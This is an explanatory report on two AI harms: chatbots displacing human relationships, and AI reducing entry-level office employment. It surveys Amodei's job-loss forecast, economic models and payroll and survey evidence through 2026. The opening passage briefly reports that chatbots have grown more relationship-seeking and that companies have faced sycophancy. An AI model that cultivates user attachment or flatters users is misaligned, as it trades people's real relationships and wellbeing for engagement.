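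Trials helped to show cause and effect, but the effects they found were also small. Hunt Allcott and colleagues, whose method Zhao and colleagues adapted, paid people to leave Facebook for six weeks before the 2020 US election. This improved their emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations on average, which is far too little to explain a steep rise in teenage depression by itself.

Such trials may also miss harm that affects a whole group. A high-school student told a researcher quoted by The 74 that nobody dances at prom any more because someone will film it and post it on Instagram. A girl who deletes her account still won't dance, since her classmates could film her. A trial that compared her with them would find no difference, although Instagram had changed the evening for all of them. Chatbots could have similar effects. If a man's friends take their problems to ChatGPT, they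 ring him less often whether or not he uses it himself, so a trial in which only he gives it up would underestimate the harm.

The comparison with social media gives some support to those who doubt the harm. Billions of people have used social media for years, and researchers still disagree about how much damage it did. They may still disagree about chatbots in 2036. An important difference is that social media mostly connects people with other people, however badly, while a chatbot can take a friend's place in the conversation.

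### How strong the case is for ranking this harm first

Relational harm does not require a breakthrough in AI. Several of these trials used GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots. This is good reason to rank relational harm as the harm most likely to be affecting large numbers of people already.

Chatbots could also become more absorbing without becoming more intelligent. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was still less relationship-seeking than the version that produced the most attachment in their trial. Companies could reverse this trend, as some have begun to do with sycophancy, but users' preferences give them a reason not to.

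The main weakness of this case is that the effects are small. The clearest results are around 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, several trials found no effect on loneliness, and some people benefit. The harm would have to grow many times larger, or also weaken institutions, to become a catastrophe.

The harm may also be reversible. People became less lonely within two weeks of giving up AI, a result that best supports displacement but also suggests that adults can recover quickly. They had made friends before chatbots existed and could go back to them. A 13-year-old who takes every quarrel to a chatbot may never learn how to make up with a friend, and would then have fewer friendships to go back to.

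Almost nobody has tested how chatbots affect loneliness and relationships. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations about a problem at school, one with a chatbot that talked like a friend and the other with a chatbot that said it had no feelings. More children preferred the friendly chatbot, and those who did had worse relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than the rest. The children only read the conversations, so the experiment shows which children such a chatbot attracts but not how years of using it would affect them. Thao Ha, a developmental psychologist quoted in *Teens turn to AI chatbots for advice, experts warn of risks*, says nobody is yet collecting rigorous long-term data on teenagers.

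## The forecast that AI will remove half of entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Today's older teenagers will start looking for office jobs around 2030, near the end of that period.

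### What Amodei has predicted

The forecast covers May 2026 to May 2030. Amodei said "could" and gave no probability, so an ordinary labour market in June 2030 would be evidence against the forecast but wouldn't disprove it. Anyone can check the unemployment figure, but entry-level white-collar jobs are harder to count because official US statistics have no such category. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as the number of people under 25 working in occupations where current AI can do a large share of the tasks.

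The two parts of the forecast don't have to come true together. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so about six more workers in every hundred would have to be out of work for it to reach 10%. If half of all entry-level office workers lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise that much only if entry-level office workers made up 12% of the workforce. For it to reach 20%, they would have to make up about 32%, which is half of all knowledge workers, going by the figures in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* (2026). The upper end of Amodei's range therefore requires many experienced people to lose their jobs too. But half of the entry-level jobs could disappear with little rise in unemployment if graduates found other work or stayed at university.

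Amodei has since repeated the forecast with small changes. In a television interview in November 2025, he kept the window of one to five years but said the scale and timing were hard to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. Fortune (2026) reports that he made the same prediction at Davos in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from that month, he wrote that AI could "displace" half of these jobs and later referred to them "being disrupted", which may not mean that they disappear. He also wrote that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

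In May 2026 Amodei described a gentler outcome. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei immediately added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a big disruption. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote of a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss from AI. He had not claimed in his original forecast that the losses would last.

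Some critics dismiss Amodei's warnings as advertising for the AI he sells, but he has also proposed a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models, which would cost his own company money. The record of similar predictions is a better reason for caution. Garicano notes in *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off* that Sam Altman has been predicting mass job losses since at least 2015.

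### How automation changes total pay

Economists often analyse automation with a model developed by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In it, a job is a bundle of tasks, and firms give each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. In Anthropic's example, AI might take over a nurse's charts and supply orders and help her draft discharge instructions, but it can't bathe a patient.

In this model, automation displaces workers from some tasks, such as keeping charts. It also makes goods and services cheaper, so people buy more of them and firms need more workers for the tasks that machines cannot do. New tasks also appear, such as checking how well an AI system decides which patients to treat first. Workers as a whole lose out if displacement outweighs the other two effects.

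Amodei's 90% example depends on the second effect. If AI does 90% of the work on each contract, lawyers' total hours stay the same only if clients order ten times as many contracts. Demand might grow that much for software, which companies could use in many more places if it were cheap. It's less likely to for wills, since most people need only one at a time.

Total pay equals output multiplied by labour's share of it. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of that, so total pay is 60. AI then raises output to 130. If labour's share falls to 50%, total pay rises to 65, but if it falls to 40%, total pay drops to 52. Total pay stays at 60 if the share falls to about 46%.

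*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), produced for Anthropic, calculates three such cases for the US economy in 2030. The table sets output without AI at 100 and multiplies the paper's figures to give total pay, which would be 60 without AI.

| Scenario | Output | Labour's share | Total pay | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 101.6 | 59.4% | 60.4 | 0.1 points higher than without AI |
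| Substantial | 108.3 | 56.1% | 60.8 | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 132.4 | 45.2% | 59.8 | nearly 12% |

Total pay is almost the same in all three scenarios, but it is divided differently among workers. In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five "cognitive" workers (managers, professionals, and sales and office staff) is unemployed. Those who keep their jobs earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, while workers in other jobs, such as electricians, earn 34% more. An accountant could retrain as an electrician, but this takes time, and unemployment rises while people are trying to switch.

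The results also depend on how easily buyers can replace one task with another, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ. Spending on one task relative to another is proportional to their relative cost raised to the power 1 − σ. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing contracts to a quarter of its current level, relative spending on contract review falls to the square root of a quarter, or half, and a larger share of spending goes to tasks that people still do. If σ were above 1, spending would shift towards the cheaper AI tasks. Published estimates range from below 1 to above it, so the model's results may be too favourable to workers.

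### Why job loss could be the most probable harm

Large-scale job loss could happen even if every AI system works as its makers intend, as long as managers respond to lower costs in the usual way. Axios expected companies first to stop creating new jobs, then to stop replacing people who leave, and only later to replace the remaining staff with AI. A company can take the first two steps without dismissing or even informing anyone. Axios asks its own managers to explain why AI won't do a job before they can hire someone for it.

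Amodei also argues that workers will have fewer other jobs to move into than in earlier periods of automation. When machines took over farm work, farmers could move to factories. But junior jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar abilities, so AI that can do one will probably do the others. AI companies also look for tasks that their models do badly and train the next models on them. Early image generators, for example, often drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and developers soon fixed this.

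AI capabilities have risen quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

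An AI agent that fails more than half the time can still replace people. Suppose a company pays freelancers $500 per project, an AI attempt costs $20, and checking the result costs $60. The company tries AI first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. With a success rate of 2.5%, the average project costs $568, which is more than using only freelancers. At 41.3%, the average is $374. The break-even point is a success rate of 16%. With these invented prices, AI could improve for years without taking any work from freelancers, and then take two-fifths of their projects soon after it passed that point. A lack of job losses so far is therefore only weak evidence that they won't come.

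The index probably overstates how much of an ordinary job AI can do, because a freelance project has a written brief and a clear end, while a junior employee may spend half the morning finding out what her boss wants and who has the right spreadsheet. The example also works only if the company can recognise bad work for $60, which may be impossible with a tax opinion or a structural drawing.

### Slow organisations and new kinds of work

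*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them, which each happen at their own pace. Similarly, American factories took roughly four decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

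Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the core of this argument, although they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They think human and organisational change will limit the pace of transformation more than the technology will. For example, AI may speed up the search for new drugs, but clinical trials still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

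Amodei replies that his forecast already allows for slow adoption. He expects AI to be technically able to do most or all jobs in much less than five years, but forecasts job losses over a longer period because some companies will take years to adopt it. He also expects start-ups to take business from companies that adopt it too slowly.

The slow-diffusion argument is a good reason to doubt that half of these jobs will disappear by 2030, but a weaker reason to expect little harm to graduates. A hospital may need years to reorganise its wards around AI, but a bank can halve its graduate intake at one budget meeting. The bank would still have to reorganise enough for its remaining staff and AI to do the work, though much less than the hospital would.

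Other economists emphasise new work. David Autor and colleagues found in 2024 that about 60% of US workers in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. No one in 1940 could have listed those jobs, and no one today can list the jobs that will replace the ones now at risk. But Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated in 2019 that new tasks roughly offset automation in the United States between 1947 and 1987, then fell behind over the next three decades.

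Amodei replies that AI will be good at the new tasks too. If he is right, the record since 1940 is a poor guide, because no earlier machine could learn the new jobs as fast as people could. Some new tasks might stay with people because customers want a human or the law requires one, but he doubts there are enough of these to employ nearly everyone.

He also discusses comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. People would do the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest, but that work wouldn't necessarily pay a decent wage. If AI can do an hour of someone's work for 50 cents and is available without limit, an employer focused on costs won't pay that person more than 50 cents an hour. Wages could stay higher if computing power were scarce and companies needed it for more valuable work.

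*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) separates two futures that forecasts of job loss often combine. In one, people face a hard transition from old work to new. In the other, machines become so capable and cheap that human expertise loses its economic value.

Their earlier work also shows why counting jobs can miss part of the harm. If a machine takes over the easy tasks in an occupation, the remaining job needs more expertise and pays better, but fewer people can do it. If the machine takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the job and wages fall. Satellite navigation did this to taxi drivers who had spent years memorising streets. AI could similarly lower junior lawyers' pay without reducing their number.

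### What economists and forecasters expect

In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil divides the debate into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei and Korinek, expect AI to replace a large portion of white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The "patient", including Narayanan and Kapoor, expect gradual change over several decades or longer. The "excited", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AI to create more opportunities for workers than it eliminates.

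Most published economic estimates imply much less unemployment by 2030 than Amodei's forecast. Korinek and colleagues matched their scenarios to earlier work on growth and productivity. Acemoglu's estimate is slightly below their modest scenario, and 2023 forecasts from banks and consultancies are close to their substantial scenario, in which unemployment is 4.6%. Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range of 10–20%, and it resembles studies that assume AI can do everything people can. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios.

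Their model could underestimate unemployment because it excludes recessions, advances in robotics, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less, causing further layoffs. But some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that AI-exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) quotes Korinek as expecting to see within a year or two how fast capabilities and adoption are growing.

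Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and one of Korinek's co-authors, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. His reasons, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, are that he found no occupation in which Claude handles every task and that complex work still needs people to direct AI and catch its errors. McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts could both be right, because McCrory's ends in July 2027 and Amodei's runs until 2030.

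Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's future capabilities and use. Typical answers, when put into the model, imply unemployment of around 5% in 2030. About 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. Most AI experts in Pew's 2025 study did not expect fewer jobs even over 20 years.

Forecasts of AI capability are easier to find than forecasts of employment, and people often confuse the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, for example, expected AI to outperform top professionals across non-physical work only around the middle of the century. This suggests the panel would find Amodei's timetable too fast, although forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Both forecasts could still be right, because a company can replace a trainee with AI that is far worse than a top professional.

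The wording of a question can also change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A date for mass unemployment based on such surveys could therefore be wrong by decades.

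### How much harm job loss does, and when it lasts

Losing a job can reduce a person's income long after they find new work. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) studied long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers were in trouble. In the long term, their annual earnings were about 25% lower than those of similar workers who stayed employed. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter later found that men who lost jobs in this way had a 10–15% higher annual risk of death even 20 years afterwards.

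Job loss is more damaging when many people lose work at the same time. Steven Davis and von Wachter estimated in 2011 that men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their lifetimes if unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. Under Amodei's forecast, unemployment would be above 8%. Even if 5 million Americans earning $60,000 lost only 1.4 years' pay each, the total would be $420 billion, more than four times the financial threshold for a catastrophic outcome in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

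These studies mostly concern experienced men, many of them in manufacturing, so they may not apply to a 22-year-old who can't find a first job. Research on people who graduate in a recession is closer to that case. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less and caught up within ten years. They did so partly by moving to better employers as the economy recovered, which they could not do if AI had permanently reduced demand for their skills.

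Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out most of this lasting harm. In the model, a displaced office worker who finds a job in another occupation immediately earns as much as everyone else there, even if years of their experience are no longer useful. The model may therefore correctly predict how many people become unemployed but underestimate how much they lose.

A long hiring freeze could also be hard to reverse. Experienced lawyers and engineers start as juniors, so firms that hire none from 2027 to 2032 will have few people with ten years' experience in 2040. If AI cannot do the senior work by then, those firms will face a shortage they cannot fix quickly. The shortage would be expensive, but they could begin training people again.

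Job loss becomes permanent for society only if demand for human labour doesn't recover. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital (featured on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, 2024). If automation is slow enough, people always have work to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to how complex a task people can do, and AI passes it, wages collapse. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, however, concludes that wages could rise or fall under full automation, because output would grow enormously while labour's share of it plunged.

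Even permanent job loss does not have to make people poor. In the example where total pay falls from 60 to 52, the income of capital owners rises from 40 to 78. Taxing about a tenth of the owners' new income would raise 8, enough to replace the lost pay and still leave the owners with far more than before. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework published alongside Amodei's essay, proposes wage insurance and training grants if unemployment is around 5%, and expanded unemployment benefits if it is around 10%. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, it proposes lasting income for a large share of the workforce, perhaps through a basic income or public ownership of shares.

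Such payments would not restore the purpose that many people find in work, which Amodei considers the more important problem. They would also last only as long as governments kept taxing the owners of AI, which is less certain once workers can no longer strike.

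## What payroll and unemployment records show so far

Six months into the period that Amodei's forecast covers, US unemployment was 4.0%, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Employers had 6,000 fewer people on their payrolls in November 2026 than in October, a tiny change in a workforce of more than 160 million. But a national average can hide a sharp change in a small group, so economists have looked separately at young people in the occupations that AI could affect most. Payroll records show a large gap opening for this group, while unemployment surveys show almost none.

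### The Stanford payroll study

The payroll evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 million and 5 million full-time employees each month.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ranked occupations by their exposure to language models, using a measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024. A task counts fully if a language model could halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four that count fully and two that count half, therefore scores 0.5. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors then divided the occupations into five groups by score. Software developers and customer service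 staff are near the top, and cleaners are near the bottom.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Workers aged 35–40 | +11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −2% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Workers aged 22–25 in the other three fifths | +10% |

The comparison starts in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations at that time, there were 89 in June 2026. If their number had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations, there would have been 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore report a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the economy.

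The gap arose because firms hired fewer young people in highly exposed occupations, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Young people already working in jobs such as claims handling have therefore probably kept them, but those looking for similar work are struggling to find it.

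The study also looks at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's classification of Claude conversations by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the chatbot. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where handing over tasks was one standard deviation more common. The difference was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Young workers' employment did not fall in this way in occupations where people mostly worked with Claude. The decline was also sharpest in the states that use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as their number of technology firms.

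Base pay hardly diverged between occupations exposed to AI and other occupations. But the pay data Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed jobs, so they could miss cuts to young people's total pay.

### Could something else explain the gap?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that job postings in occupations exposed to AI were already falling more than others before ChatGPT came out, and that the timing of the decline fits higher interest rates better.

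David Deming, an economist at Harvard, also dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT, but he suspects remote work caused it. Managers may hesitate to hire beginners who won't work alongside colleagues in person. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

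Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested these explanations by comparing young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| What they adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
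| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap, because the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, mostly have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which suggests they aren't the main cause.

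Remote work explains a little more. Economists Lambert and Schindler found that adjusting for it considerably weakened the link with AI in data from online professional profiles and job postings. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data, the link remained. Young workers also fared worse in exposed jobs that people can't easily do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The effects of remote work and AI may be hard to separate completely, because firms that switched to remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI.

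A slump in technology hiring is a less likely explanation. The gap barely changes when computer occupations are excluded, and it shrinks only slightly when technology firms are excluded. These results also count against the explanation that the gap came from a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive for US companies.

Education is the hardest factor to adjust for, because graduates tend to work in exposed jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. If AI is replacing the formal knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. But 9 points is better if the pandemic left students less prepared for work, because the unadjusted figure then includes damage that AI didn't cause. Exposed occupations also fell behind among jobs that few graduates do, so education is unlikely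 to be the whole explanation. After all three adjustments, however, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes zero.

The number of workers aged 22 to 25 also depends heavily on new hires, because almost everyone who was in that age group in November 2022 was older by June 2026. Hiring has slowed across the US economy, which could hurt exposed occupations more even without AI, because people often enter them only after college. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which makes this explanation less convincing.

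Young workers' employment in exposed occupations was also shifting relative to the least exposed occupations before ChatGPT. It rose by about 13 points during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and waiters could not, then fell by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018 and 2019 level. The pandemic boom had largely unwound by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, so the end of the pandemic can't easily account for the later decline.

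The timing is less clear within firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, adjusted for changes in each firm's total employment and found that the decline became significant only in 2024. That fits AI fairly well, because firms needed time to adopt it, but it suggests that other factors caused at least part of the earlier decline. The August revision no longer uses these within-firm estimates for its main figure, partly because they depended more on how the researchers processed the data. Their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), says this raises legitimate questions about how much of the decline AI caused and how well the results apply to the wider economy.

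### Smaller gaps in national data

ADP's clients are not a random sample of US employers. The sample has few firms with under ten employees and too many workers in exposed occupations, and it includes only firms that survived the whole period.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors compared ADP's payroll records with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the survey, with a confidence interval from −5.5 to +1.1. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement was in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed exposed young workers doing much better than others. Some of that may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey to allow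 for migration.

These figures support a narrower conclusion than the 19% headline. Young people's employment in exposed office jobs has probably fallen behind in industries that employ many analysts, programmers and bank staff. This is much less certain for the whole economy, because small firms and start-ups could have hired some of the people ADP's clients did not.

*AI and the US labour market* (Moder and Pommer, 2026), a European Central Bank study, uses an index that considers both a job's exposure to AI and whether AI complements the work. A computer science teacher and a programmer have the same exposure, but the teacher has a lower risk of replacement. Between 2019 and 2025, US employment fell by more than 4% in high-risk occupations and rose by 13% in low-risk ones. Adjusted for industry, the difference in growth was about 15 percentage points.

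Moder and Pommer attribute this to AI and found that it accelerated after ChatGPT's release. But their figure starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic, and they did not check which employers had adopted AI. Their result also covers workers of all ages, whereas the payroll study found little difference among experienced workers. The choice of index and starting year may explain much of the gap between the two studies. Neither team found a clear effect on pay.

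### What unemployment surveys found in summer 2026

If employers were hiring far fewer beginners, unemployment among new graduates should have been high in summer 2026. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer in education. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year, so the paper compares summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

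Fairlie and Wu found no spike, and young graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate excludes anyone who has not looked for work in the past four weeks, so they added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't looking. This raised the rate by nearly two points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence linking higher unemployment in 2026 to occupations where remote work is available, which fits Deming's explanation.

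A statistically insignificant result does not rule out a moderate rise in unemployment. If a survey reached 1,000 recent graduates in each of two summers and 7% were unemployed, chance alone could make the two rates differ by about 2.2 percentage points. Finding no significant change in such a survey would be good evidence against a surge in graduate unemployment, but much weaker evidence against a one-point rise.

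On 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed the spread of AI either. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes a broadly weakening labour market in which employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, but more slowly.

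EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not responsible for the weakness, because unemployment has risen among young people with and without degrees. But AI could have harmed both groups, since people without degrees also do exposed work. Many customer service workers and receptionists have no degree, and the payroll study found declines in such jobs too.

### Missing jobs and announced layoffs

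The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimated how many white-collar jobs there would be now if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. Their estimate is about 33.4 million, which is 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

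The fall of 700,000 is a count, but the 1.5 million shortfall is based on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its earlier pace. The whole shortfall disappears if growth after 2019 would have been about 0.65 percentage points a year lower for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

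Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill. It also relies on companies' own explanations, and executives may prefer to blame AI rather than admit that sales are poor.

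These announcements vary widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks them, recorded 38,579 job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, then 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Companies' ability to replace people can hardly have changed that much in six months, so the monthly figures are a poor measure of it.

The June estimate from Goldman's economists was that AI removes about 11,000 more jobs a month than it creates in the industries it affects. At that pace, AI would take more than 70 years to remove the roughly 10 million jobs needed to push unemployment to 10%. The pace may rise, but it is far below what Amodei's forecast would require. Some occupations have already changed much more. Employment in US call centres was 39% below its earlier trend, according to Goldman research described in Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos*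 (2026).

Construction jobs connected with data centres were 319,000 above their normal trend, so AI may so far have supported more US jobs than companies say it has eliminated. But these jobs are temporary, and few have probably gone to unemployed marketing graduates.

### What happened at firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations is an indirect way to look for AI's effects, because two firms that employ accountants may use AI very differently. Denmark records which firms use AI and every wage payment they make. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a working paper from the Danish central bank, uses these records to follow firms that first adopted AI in 2023.

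Firms that adopt AI are larger than others and employ more people in exposed occupations. Bonin and colleagues therefore measured each firm's employment against its own earlier trend before comparing adopters with non-adopters. Two years after adoption, employment at adopters had fallen 6% further below trend than at non-adopters, and by late 2025 the gap was 11%. Adopters hired less but did not lay off more people, and wages did not change. Employment in their exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

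This is some of the best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring, but firms choose when to adopt it. A company whose growth spurt is ending might buy AI tools to save money, and it would fall behind its own trend even if the tools had no effect. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, so it does not directly confirm the findings from ADP's mostly larger clients. These small firms employ too few people to affect total Danish employment. Exposed industries as a whole lost jobs, but only about a quarter of that loss came from adoption.

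Employers' answers to surveys suggest an even smaller effect. OECD's *The employment impact of AI* finds no widespread displacement in surveys of employers and workers, though it reports a larger risk for people early in their careers. Infobae reports that 11% of firms using AI had cut staff in the past year, compared with 12% of firms not using it. Only a third of those that had cut staff said AI played any role in the decision. Of that third, 47% said inexperienced employees suffered more, and 9% said experienced employees did.

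Sostav's *ИИ пока не приводит к массовым увольнениям*, a Russian report on the same survey, adds that 38% of the firms that had cut staff because of AI did so by pausing hiring, 28% by dismissing people and 31% by doing both. A manager who decides not to advertise a job may not think of that as a staff cut, so surveys like this probably miss some of AI's effect on employment.

Job advertisements in Europe do not show the same difference by age. In France, jobs with ten percentage points more exposure to AI than others in the same sector have had 12.4% lower growth in vacancies since ChatGPT's release. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) takes this figure from a study by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory. The study found similar gaps in Germany and Sweden. French vacancies requiring more than four years' experience fell about as far behind as those for beginners.

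An equal fall in vacancies at every level of seniority can still be consistent with the US payroll data, because it can affect employment very unequally. If an accounting firm stops advertising jobs at every level, a 45-year-old accountant may be unable to move to a better job, but she keeps the one she has and still counts as employed. A 22-year-old looking for a first job may remain without one.

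### Why fewer hires may not raise unemployment

The 19% shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed occupations with their employment in other occupations, so it isn't the share of young workers without jobs. Suppose 100 young people work in each group, and ten who would have become marketing assistants become dental assistants instead. Each switch lowers the first number and raises the second, leaving 90 in exposed jobs and 110 in the others. That is a shortfall of 18%, although nobody is unemployed.

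Something close to this happened at the firms in ADP's records. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups. Employment of young workers in those groups then fell by 11%, or about six jobs, while the other groups added about four. The total number of young workers at these firms therefore fell by only 2%, while employment across all ages rose by 6%.

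People these firms did not hire could also have joined a smaller company, gone to graduate school or stopped looking for work. None of them would count as unemployed, although Fairlie and Wu's wider measure would include those who still wanted a job.

The studies also compare different people. Fairlie and Wu compared graduates with non-graduates, and 2026 with earlier years. If AI has gradually reduced hiring in both groups since 2023, this comparison would miss part of the effect, because the figures for non-graduates and for earlier years would already include some of it. Studies that sort unemployed people by occupation miss graduates who have never had a job, because those graduates have no previous occupation to record.

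These differences mean that most of the findings could be true together, but they do not show that AI caused the payroll gap. If the real national gap is as small as the American Community Survey estimate, there may be little disagreement between the findings to explain.

### What is established about harm to young workers

The US firms in ADP's sample employ fewer young people in AI-exposed occupations than they would have if those jobs had kept pace with others, because they hired less. AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. It probably explains part of the hiring gap, given the Danish results and the concentration of losses where people hand tasks over to AI, but nobody has shown how much.

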